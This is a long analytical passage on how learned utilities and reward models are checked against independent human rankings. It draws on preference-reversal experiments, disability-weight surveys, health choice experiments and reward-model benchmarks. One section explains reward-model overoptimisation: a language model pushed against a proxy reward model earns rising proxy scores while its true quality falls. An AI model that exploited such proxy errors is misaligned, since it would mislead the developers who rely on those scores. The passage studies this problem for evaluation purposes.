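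Preference reversals show how hard it can be to choose among these explanations. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired a fairly safe bet with a long shot that had about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

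In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The table gives the results for six pairs.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

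Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random mistakes could explain this. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Both error rates cancel out of the equations, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031)/(0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) = 0.29.

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. Noise would then make the two kinds of reversal equally common, whereas they occurred in 42.5% and 3.1% of cases.

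A second experiment suggested that people use different information when choosing between bets than when pricing them. Across 49 pairs, the amounts people could lose affected only which bet they chose, and the amounts they could win affected only the prices they set. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point.

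The effect persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for money and answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still made reversals of the predicted kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic released part of an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, yet had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and prices were both reliable, but they implied opposite preferences. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer.

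Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning how the conflict could make them lose points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Economists were sceptical of these results. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But the reversals persisted despite stronger incentives and stricter controls, and many later experiments have replicated them.

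Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether the form of the question was responsible for preference reversals. In their study, 184 people chose repeatedly between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and between each of these bets and various sums of money. From the choices between bets and money, they inferred how much each bet was worth to each person. They also asked participants four times to value each bet directly.

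| | Values inferred from choices | Direct valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who usually chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Most people's choices were consistent with one another, but their direct valuations implied a different order. When participants could have £11 instead of the long shot, they chose the long shot only 15% of the time. Yet 85 of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, while choosing the safe bet all eight times.

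The correlations have the pattern that Campbell and Fiske warn about, in which the method of asking matters more than whose preferences are being measured. People's direct valuations of two different long shots had a rank correlation of 0.92. For the same long shot, their direct valuations and the values inferred from their choices had a rank correlation of only 0.17.

Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on which answers show true preferences. For predicting future choices, the values inferred from choices are the obvious ones to use. If the goal is to find a ranking in people's minds, Campbell and Fiske's third explanation, that no single ranking governs both tasks, is a serious possibility. Lichtenstein and Slovic write that attempts to infer utility functions from either bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion".

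When learned utilities disagree with a ranking by price, a researcher should change one feature of the comparison at a time before rejecting the utilities or the ranking. Loomes and Pogrebna kept the people and the bets the same but replaced the request for a price with a series of choices. Most of the disagreement disappeared, which suggests that the form of the question was its main cause.

### Untested options and the gaps between utilities

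Even when an independent ranking is accurate, agreement with it shows only that the learned utility ranks the tested options correctly. Suppose answers get better with length up to 500 words and worse beyond that, while the learned utility keeps rising with length. If all the test answers have between 100 and 500 words, the two rankings match perfectly. But the learned utility will score a 2,000-word answer above a 1,000-word one, even though the shorter answer is better.

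If the test answers are a random sample of the answers a reward model will score, agreement on the sample is a fair guide to agreement on the rest. But in this example, training a language model to get higher scores would reward answers longer than any in the test.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between utilities. Suppose five options have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in the same order as the independent ranking. Squaring them gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the rank correlation is still 1. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of utilities is 0.96, so it would hardly reveal the change either.

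The difference matters when a decision involves risk. With the original utilities, the middle option is worth 2, and so is a coin toss between the best and the worst. With the squared utilities, the middle option is worth 4 and the coin toss 8. An AI system that maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between the two under the original utilities but choose the coin toss under the squared ones, although both sets of utilities agree perfectly with the ranking.

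## What comparisons with independent rankings have found

Researchers have compared learned utilities, or the choices used to learn them, with other evidence in public health, food psychology, health economics and AI development. Some asked people in another country the same question. Others asked the same people a different question or looked at their real choices. Agreement has generally been highest where the ranking used for comparison was least independent.

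### Which of two people is healthier?

The largest body of evidence concerns disability weights, which epidemiologists use to add up the harm from illness and early death. A weight of 0 means no loss of health, and a weight of 1 means a loss equivalent to death. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates this harm worldwide, originally based its weights on the judgments of a small group of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012).

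Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and picked the healthier one. The researchers interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 took part online. They used probit regression, which is Thurstone's model with Gaussian noise, to estimate the severity of 220 health states from 379,492 choices. They used a separate set of questions to place the results on the scale from 0 to 1.

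Salomon and colleagues also fitted the model to each survey separately. The results correlated with those from the pooled data at 0.9 or higher everywhere except Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. They concluded that people in very different societies judge losses of health in much the same way.

The pooled data include each survey's own choices, which raises these correlations. Suppose there are six surveys of equal size and any two of them correlate at r. Each survey's correlation with the average of all six is then

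√((1 + 5r)/6),

which reaches 0.9 when r is only 0.77. A fairer comparison is between the web survey, in which 93% of respondents had higher education, and the Tanzanian survey, in which 35% had no schooling. These two had no respondents in common and still correlated at 0.89. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, later repeated the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and found correlations of 0.855 to 0.944 between pairs of countries.

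Different populations gave similar answers, but they were all asked the same question about the same descriptions. Critics objected that this agreement did not show what people took "healthier" to mean. In everyday speech, someone with a fever is ill, while someone who is deaf or has lost a limb may be in excellent health. If people everywhere make this distinction, their answers will agree without measuring what the epidemiologists wanted to measure.

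Some of the 2010 weights fit this explanation. Mild diarrhoea had a weight of 0.061, higher than those for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck (0.047), the loss of both arms with treatment (0.044) and complete hearing loss (0.033). Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, which they suggest may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the older set to 0.20.

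They also suspected that some descriptions had left out too much, and a revision for the 2013 edition supported this. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) combined the old data with the new European surveys and used revised descriptions for 30 health states. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once its description mentioned the effects of social isolation. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised that injury's weight from 0.047 to 0.296.

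Overall, the old and new weights correlated at 0.992, partly because about half of the respondents were the same. So the weight of a particular condition can change sixfold even when the overall correlation is close to 1. Nor was the change foreseeable from the high correlations between countries in 2010, because every country had used the same incomplete descriptions.

Agreement is lower with weights from other studies. For 126 roughly comparable health states, the 2010 weights correlated at 0.70 with the older ones. *Review of disability weight studies* found rank correlations of 0.107 to 0.515 between the 2010 weights and three other sets for 12 diseases. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, the rankings from two Indian states correlated at 0.82 with each other but only 0.104 with the global weights.

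These differences may come from who was asked as well as from the methods. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in Zimbabwe in which health professionals ranked 22 conditions much as the original expert panel had (rank correlation 0.912). The professionals' ranking agreed much less with that of the Zimbabwean public (0.341).

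Neethling and colleagues put the 2010 question to 677 residents of Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. The resulting weights explained 44% of the variance in the global weights, a correlation of 0.66. Each resident also said how many years of life they would give up to avoid one of ten health problems. Comparing the two sets of answers is close to an ideal test, because the people and the descriptions stayed the same while the question changed.

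The two sets of answers did not match, and the published weights for eight of the conditions give a rank correlation of −0.14. An untreated leg amputation was the third worst of 51 states according to the binary choices, but the eighth worst of ten according to the years people would give up. The second ranking is noisy because only 54 to 83 people considered each condition. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which ranking is wrong. The researchers set aside the answers about years and used the global weights to scale their results, which may have raised the correlation of 0.66.

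Larger samples have not removed the anomalies. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* and found a high correlation with the 2013 weights, yet 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two. Their weight for a moderate acute infection was 0.424, against 0.242 for a severe one. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) point out in a *Letter to the editor* that in a Chinese survey of 468,541 people, complete hearing loss was weighted as less serious than severe hearing loss. With so many respondents, random noise is an unlikely explanation.

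The weights remain in use. According to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, the 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study drew on the same surveys. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a 2026 critique, still cites the Cape Town results as evidence that the weights do not fit poorer communities.

### Choosing between snacks

In laboratory studies of food, the people who make the choices also provide the second ranking. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* describes a design common to six studies. Participants first see snacks one at a time and either rate how much they would like to eat each one or bid money for it. They then see the snacks in pairs and pick which of the two they would rather eat at the end of the session. Each participant makes between 100 and 240 choices.

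Participants bid in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. A computer draws a random price, and the participant buys the snack at that price if their bid was at least as high. The bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay, so their best strategy is to bid exactly what the snack is worth to them. Participants have no such incentive to rate snacks accurately, because a careless rating has no consequences for them.

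In *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2023) found in two experiments that ordinary ratings predicted later choices between foods better than bids did. Giving people an incentive to rate accurately did not improve the predictions. As with the bets that Loomes and Pogrebna studied, asking for a price seems to bring in considerations that don't affect a choice, so when learned utilities disagree with bids, the bids may be at fault.

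Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because agreement is easier when the options are widely spaced. Two of the six studies allowed the snacks in a pair to differ by up to five rating points, and another allowed a difference of only one. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* describes a design that separates easy pairs from hard ones. The experimenters ranked 138 foods by each participant's ratings, then paired every food once with a neighbour in the ranking and once with a food 68 places away.

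The main weakness of these studies is that the same person rates the foods and chooses between them in quick succession. An attractive package could raise both a snack's rating and its chance of being chosen. Participants may also remember their ratings and choose accordingly.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people bid up to $3 for each of 60 snacks, had a chance to revise every bid, and then made choices. The paper models value as something people construct while choosing. If that is right, a choice that contradicts an earlier bid need not be a mistake, because the snack's value to the person may have changed.

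### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Health economists often want to know how many people would use a treatment or service that does not exist yet. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between two or more hypothetical versions that differ in features such as cost or frequency of treatment, and can usually refuse them all. A model estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from utility, and predicts who would accept the real treatment or service. Researchers can check these predictions when people face a similar choice in real life. For instance, *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared parents' hypothetical choices with their decisions about vaccinating their newborns against hepatitis B.

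Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found only eight studies that compared the experiments' predictions with people's real choices, and could pool the results of six. The experiments correctly identified 88% of the people who accepted the real option but only 34% of those who refused it. Quaife and colleagues concluded that the method can produce "reasonable predictions of health-related behaviors".

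That seems generous. Of 844 individual predictions, 75% were correct, which leaves about 211 errors. In 65% of these, or about 137 cases, the model predicted that someone would accept but the person refused. If those 137 are the 66% of refusers whom the experiments missed, about 208 people refused and 636, or three-quarters, accepted. Predicting that everyone would accept, without using the experiments, would therefore have been right just as often.

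The error matters more for unpopular services. Suppose only 30% of people would really use a service, and the model identifies accepters and refusers at the same rates as before. It will predict an uptake of

0.88 × 30% + 0.66 × 70% = 73%.

Quaife and colleagues also warn that many studies followed up only some participants. If people who had accepted were easier to follow up, the true accuracy would be even lower.

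*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the analysis with ten studies. The share of accepters correctly identified was almost unchanged, at 89%, while the share of refusers rose to 52%. Overall accuracy, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.81. The improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for refusers overlap widely (23–46% in the first analysis and 32–72% in the second). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Refusals were predicted better in clinical settings, and acceptance was predicted better for prevention, such as vaccines and screening, than for treatment.

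None of the studies tested whether people make the trade-offs that the learned utilities imply, such as paying $20 more to take a tablet instead of having an injection. The studies checked only whether people accepted the option they were offered, so they provide evidence about the difference in utility between that option and doing nothing, but little evidence about the utilities of individual features.

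Real behaviour is also an imperfect standard. Someone who chooses a vaccination in a survey and never gets one may have exaggerated their interest, or may have wanted the vaccine and forgotten the appointment. Utilities learned from the survey are wrong in both cases if they are meant to predict behaviour, but they may be right about the person who forgot if they are meant to represent what people would choose without error.

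The evidence from transport is less direct. Quaife and colleagues mention three meta-analyses of how much people say they would pay for something, in a literature drawn mostly from transport. The median biases ranged from 25% to 300%. Participants generally stated an amount of money instead of choosing between options. A bias that multiplied every amount by the same factor would not change how the options rank.

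### Reward models and human judgments

A direct way to check a reward model is to compare its scores with new human ratings. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) does this for models that score robot behaviour, using 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. The paper's own model had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.42 when it scored cases one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. An earlier model's correlations were 0.38 and 0.49.

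*TrustRoboReward* treats 0.50 as the threshold for a strong correlation, but that is a low standard for choosing between two options. If the model's scores and the human ratings follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.55 means that they order about 69% of pairs the same way, and 0.38 means about 63%. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human ratings. In the comparisons of research reports described earlier, two experts agreed on only 71.4% of the pairs.

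*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares human preference scores with scores from language models and reward models, first on 500 examples and then on the 325 that annotators disagreed about most. The rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.25 to 0.11 for a reward model built on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Even a good model can show a fall like this, because the maximum possible agreement is lower when annotators are divided. But the easy examples account for much of the agreement across all 500, so a developer can't assume that the model will do as well on close calls.

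Developers can also test whether reward models that score well on a benchmark are more useful in practice. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 reward models selects the answer it scores highest. The researchers rank the reward models once by the quality of the selected answers and once by benchmark score, then correlate the two rankings.

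The results of such tests vary widely. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they picked. Many of the tasks were in mathematics and programming, where a solution is right or wrong regardless of what annotators like. The ranking by response quality is therefore unusually independent, but it measures correctness rather than preference.

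For *Personalized RewardBench*, which concerns the preferences of individual users, the rank correlation was only 0.26 when developers used the reward models' scores to pick answers, and 0.37 when they used the scores to train a language model. Two competing benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

All these coefficients are values that rankings of six reward models could produce. If only six were ranked, two unrelated rankings would have a coefficient of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. In that case, the results would not establish that any of the three benchmarks predicts how useful a reward model will be, or that one predicts it better than the others.

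### What happens when a system is optimised against the scores

Agreement measured on ordinary answers can also weaken when a developer selects answers with high scores. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.70 with the true value of the answers, and both follow bell curves. Among the tenth of answers with the highest scores, the correlation is only 0.37, even though the model is unchanged. These answers have similar scores, so the model's errors account for more of the differences between them.

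This alone does not make optimisation harmful. In the same example, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers still gives 70% of the improvement that perfect scores would. The true value of the chosen answers falls only if very high scores increasingly come from errors, as with the reward model that keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops improving them.

A 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton became the standard reference on this question. They needed far more judgments than people could provide, so they used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models scored the language model's outputs higher and higher, while the large model's scores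 rose at first and then fell.

When the language model wrote n answers and a small reward model picked the best, the change in the large model's score followed the formula

change in score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. The constants a and b depend on the small reward model. The divergence for the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25.

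| Answers to choose from | d | Improvement according to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

A developer who looked only at the small model's scores would see improvement up to 10,000 answers. In the experiment, larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results.

The judge in this experiment was also a reward model, trained on human comparisons. The experiment therefore measured how far optimisation drove the small models away from the large one rather than from people. If the models shared a bias, the loss of agreement with people could be greater. The same problem arises whenever developers use one reward model to check another that learned from similar data.

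The newer benchmark results don't show how serious the problem is now. The 0.87 for *RewardBench 2* comes from picking among existing answers, which is usually a milder form of optimisation than training a language model on the scores. *Personalized RewardBench* includes such training, but the difference between its two correlations, 0.26 and 0.37, is far too small to interpret if it ranked six models. Both benchmarks compare reward models with one another, and their correlations don't track how agreement with people changes as optimisation continues. To measure that, developers would have to collect new human judgments of the optimised system's answers at several stages of training.

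### Agreement and independence compared

The table sets the results beside the features that make a second ranking independent.

| Comparison | Same people? | Same question? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability weights in four European countries | No | Yes | Correlations of 0.855 to 0.944 |
| Binary choices and years given up, Cape Town | Yes | No | Rank correlation of −0.14 |
| Snack ratings and later choices | Yes | No | Ratings predicted choices better than bids did |
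| Hypothetical and real health choices | Yes | Similar, but with real consequences | 89% of accepters and 52% of refusers identified |
| Robot reward models and human ratings | Not applicable | Varies | Rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.55 |
| *RewardBench 2* scores and quality of picks | Not applicable | No | Correlation of 0.87 |

*RewardBench 2* is the exception to the general pattern because it has both high agreement and an independent standard. This was possible because many of its tasks have correct answers, unlike questions of preference.

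Only the food and health studies tested predictions of what people do. The snack choices had real but small consequences, and people made them soon after giving the ratings. The health choices mattered more, and the errors there were mostly overestimates of how many people would accept.

Researchers can't test disability weights this way, because nobody gets to choose between deafness and a spinal cord injury. They can only change the description, the question or the people they ask. Changing the people made little difference in the original surveys, but adding a few words about isolation or incontinence to the descriptions raised the weights of some conditions substantially.

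## From the order of options to the strength of preference

Epidemiologists need disability weights to give the relative severity of health problems as well as their order. They multiply each weight by the number of people who have the condition and add up the results, so one person with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as much as two people with a condition weighted 0.1. If the 0.2 should be 0.3, the order stays the same but the total is wrong.

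The sizes of the gaps also matter when a decision involves risk, as in the earlier choice between a middling option and a coin toss between the best and the worst. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. The better choice depends on how bad the catastrophe is, not just on the fact that it ranks last.

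Trade-offs raise the same problem. A developer might learn one utility function for helpfulness and another for politeness, then add them together. If answer A scores 1 higher than answer B on helpfulness and 0.5 lower on politeness, A's total is 0.5 higher. If the politeness gaps should be three times as large, A's total is 0.5 lower, even though the order of the answers on each quality is the same.

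The Bradley–Terry model estimates how far apart options are as well as their order, but it infers the distances from how consistently people pick one option over another. This consistency depends partly on the strength of their preferences and partly on how they choose.

### Careful and hurried choosers

Suppose two people care equally about getting A instead of B. One chooses carefully and picks A 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. The other chooses in a hurry and picks A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, the fitted utility gap between A and B is twice as large for the careful person, as though she cared twice as much. Adding up the two people's utilities would then give her twice the influence.

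The mistake comes from the unit of measurement. If the noise in a person's choices has a scale of s, then

log-odds of A over B = (u(A) − u(B)) / s.

A utility gap of 1 with noise scale s = 0.5 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 2 with s = 1. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1 for everyone, so it assigns different utility gaps to people who differ only in noise.

Hurry does less harm to comparisons among one person's utilities if it halves all of that person's log-odds. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 then become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the middle option is still midway between the others. But a person may hurry through only some pairs, or find some differences harder to notice, and then the relative sizes of the gaps are wrong too.

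### Utility measured with gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave utility a meaning that doesn't depend on how consistently a person chooses. On their definition, if a person's favourite option, A, has a utility of 1 and their least favourite, C, has a utility of 0, the utility of an option in between, B, is a probability p. It is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, such as transitivity, acts as if maximizing the expected value of this utility.

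In the first example, a person picked A over B as often as B over C, so the Bradley–Terry model put B midway between A and C. This doesn't show that the person is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, because nobody offered them a gamble. They might dislike risk so much that they would take B unless the chance of A was above 80%. B's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility would then be 0.8, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

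The two kinds of utility can differ much more than this. Suppose again that a traveller can choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. She takes the extra dollar 99% of the time but picks Paris over Rome only 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 4.6 and 1, so the dollar seems to matter almost five times as much as the choice of city. If these were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, she would give up a certain trip to Paris for a 20% chance of Paris plus a dollar and an 80% chance of Rome, because 0.2 × 4.6 − 0.8 × 1 is greater than zero. Few people who prefer Paris would accept that gamble.

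The experimenter who ran the toy experiment with a known order hoped to avoid gamble questions. The network had given similar utilities to items in a loop, and the experimenter conjectured that people's confusion between similar options might calibrate the utilities automatically. This would work if people confused options only because the options' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities were close, and if the noise were the same for every pair. The traveller's choices violate the first condition, because she almost never overlooks the dollar even though it hardly matters to her. Options that people never confuse also provide no information about the distance between their utilities. The toy experiment couldn't test the conjecture because its choices were generated from an order alone, with no true distances to recover.

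Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility doesn't solve the problem of adding up utilities across people. Each person's zero and unit are still arbitrary, and setting everyone's favourite option to 1 and least favourite to 0 assumes everyone cares equally about the difference between the two.

### Noisy choices between gambles

People are inconsistent about gambles too. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%. A single answer therefore can't locate the point of indifference. Chen and Liu instead fit a model to many choices between gambles G and H:

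log-odds of G over H = (expected utility of G − expected utility of H) / s.

Doubling both the utilities and s doesn't change the predicted choices, so the choices alone can't determine the scale of either. Chen and Liu set the utilities of the worst and best outcomes to 0 and 1, then estimate s together with the utilities in between. If the careful and hurried people had the same attitude to risk, they would get different values of s but the same utilities.

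This model treats a sure outcome as a gamble with only one result, so it can be used to check ordinary learned utilities. In the first example, the person picked A over C 88% of the time, so 1/s is 2, and B's utility is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The model then predicts that the person will pick B over an even chance of A or C half the time. If they pick B in 62 of 100 trials, the log-odds are 0.49, which implies a utility of 0.5 + 0.49/2, or about 0.74. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, 62% is unlikely to be chance. Either the noise is different for gambles, or the person doesn't maximize expected utility. In both cases, the learned gaps would be unreliable for decisions under risk.

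Chen and Liu's method assumes that people maximize expected utility with the same amount of noise for every gamble. It also assumes that people prefer more money to less and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In simulations, these assumptions about the shape of the utility function reduced the number of questions needed. They make sense for money, but answers from a language model have no natural order as dollar amounts do.

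Chen and Liu tested the method only on a simulated person. The estimates improved as the number of questions rose to 5,000, but the errors barely shrank when s was set to a wrong value. With the paper's settings, the simulated person was so inconsistent that they would pick $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Real people should need fewer questions if they fit the model, but the simulation doesn't show whether they fit it.

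### Asking "how much more?"

A simpler approach is to ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Nuño Sempere's web tool, described in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, shows users a pair of items, such as two research papers, and asks how many times more valuable one is than the other. An answer of 50 means the user would be indifferent between one item as valuable as the better paper and fifty items each as valuable as the other.

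These answers make inconsistency easy to see. In one of Sempere's examples, the second item was worth 50 times as much as the first, and the third 100 times as much as the second. The third should therefore have been worth 5,000 times as much as the first, but the direct answer was 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the sum around the loop is

log 50 + log 100 − log 1,000 = log 5 = 1.61,

when it should be zero. This is the same test as adding log-odds around a loop, but it needs only one answer per pair instead of many repeated choices. The tool can still miss loops in the order of the items, because it uses a sorting algorithm that doesn't ask about every pair. Sempere also got fairly different answers for the same items in an earlier version of the tool, and suggests repeating the questions at different times.

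Binary choices don't provide the meaningful zero that ratios require, so a learned utility of 2 for A and 1 for B doesn't mean that A is twice as valuable. Sempere's tool assumes that every item has positive value, so it can't represent a harmful answer as having negative value. Exchanging one item for fifty others also assumes that the values of the fifty add up, which is doubtful when they are all answers to the same question.

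A researcher could test the ratios with gambles. If one item is worth 50 times as much as another, and getting nothing is worth zero, a person who maximizes expected utility should be indifferent between getting the lesser item for certain and a 1 in 50 chance of the better one. Without such a test, stated ratios may have the same problem as the prices people put on bets, which often implied a different order of preference than their choices did.

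### Comparing gaps by response time

Researchers might be able to infer the strength of a preference from response times, without asking extra questions. In their first theorem, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to identify which of two options a person prefers. In their second, they compare the utility gap in one pair of options with the gap in another. They assume that the noise in each pair is symmetric, though the amount of noise can differ between pairs.

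Suppose an annotator picks answer Z over X 80% of the time and Z over Y 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, Z leads X by 1.39 and Y by 0.41, so Y ranks above X. Response times give another way to compare these gaps. If p is the probability of picking Z in a pair, the time to compare is the one within which she made the fastest (1 − p)/p of her picks of Z. This share is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, for Z over X and 0.4/0.6, or 67%, for Z over Y. Suppose the fastest 25% of her picks of Z over X took up to 4 seconds, and the fastest 67% of her picks of Z over Y took up to 3 seconds. The shorter time indicates the larger lead, so Z leads Y by more than it leads X, and X ranks above Y, the reverse of the Bradley–Terry order.

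The method works because the noise is symmetric. If the true gap between Z and X is g, the momentary difference between them is below zero as often as above 2g. She picks X in 20% of trials, so the difference must exceed 2g in another 20%. Larger differences produce faster choices, so those trials are the fastest quarter of her picks of Z, and the slowest of them takes as long as a choice made when the difference is exactly 2g. A longer time for that slowest trial therefore means a smaller gap. Average and median times don't work because they also depend on the amount of noise.

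The theorem gives only the order of the gaps. To say that one gap is twice as large as another, we would need to know exactly how response time depends on the momentary difference. We must also assume that this relationship is the same for every pair. The traveller's quick choice of the extra dollar violates this assumption, as do annotators who need longer to read some pairs than others.

### Predicting a new comparison

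With the third theorem, a researcher can predict how often a person will pick one option over another in a pair they have never compared. The noise must have the same symmetric distribution in every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the researcher doesn't need to know the distribution's shape.

In the first example, suppose the person has compared A with C and B with C, but not A with B. They pick B over C 73% of the time. In half of the trials comparing B with C, B's momentary lead is larger than its average lead. These trials account for 50/73, or 68%, of the picks of B, and they are the fastest ones. If the person made 68% of their picks of B within 5 seconds, then a response time of 5 seconds corresponds to a difference of u(B) − u(C).

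Now suppose that 83% of the picks of A over C also took less than 5 seconds. In those trials, A's momentary lead over C was larger than u(B) − u(C). Since the noise is the same in every pair, a lead that large occurs exactly as often as the person would pick A over B. The person picks A over C 88% of the time, so the predicted share for A over B is 0.88 × 0.83, or 73%.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that response times add nothing for a researcher who already trusts a particular noise distribution, such as the logistic, and has plenty of choices. They can help when choices are scarce, as in the data for reward models. But applying either theorem requires many repetitions of each pair to estimate its distribution of response times, and developers usually have only one.

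### When caution differs

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the need for repetitions by assuming a specific model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for the two options until it favours one of them by a set amount, which we can call the person's caution. The evidence accumulates faster when the utility gap is larger. The model implies that

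log-odds = 2 × caution × gap,
average choice / average time = gap / caution,

where the average choice counts each pick of A as 1 and each pick of B as −1. The times exclude anything that isn't part of the decision, such as reading. The table applies the model to the careful and hurried people.

| | Careful person | Hurried person |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 1 |
| Caution | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks of A | 88% | 73% |
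| Log-odds | 2 | 1 |
| Average time, in the model's units | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Average choice / average time | 1 | 2 |

The careful person seems to care twice as much as the hurried person when measured by log-odds, but half as much when measured by the ratio of choice to time. Multiplying the two measures cancels caution and leaves 2 × gap², which is 2 for both people, so the gap is 1 for both. This assumes their evidence is equally noisy. If one person's evidence were twice as noisy, their gap would appear half as large, and the mistake could not be detected from their choices or times.

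Sawarni and colleagues mostly treat caution as known and equal for everyone. When it is unknown, their method recovers the gap divided by caution. They consider this sufficient for standard machine learning, but it would give wrong results for the careful and hurried people if their data were pooled.

Their method helps most when the gap is large. With a caution of 1, a person picks the better option 99.8% of the time when the gap is 3 and 99.97% of the time when it is 4. It would take thousands of choices to tell these apart, but the average decision time is 25% shorter for the larger gap. In one set of simulations, at the highest level of caution, adding response times halved the squared error in the utility gaps, from 20.2 to 10.1. The loss from picking the worse option fell by only 18%, so the times improved the estimated gaps more than the choices based on them. All the response times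 in these experiments came from the drift-diffusion model, so the method's main assumption was guaranteed to hold.

### Tests with people

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used the same ratio of choice to time on data from real people choosing between earlier and later payments. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 of each person's choices and used it to predict another 40. The average error rate was 6%, lower than for a model that used only choices.

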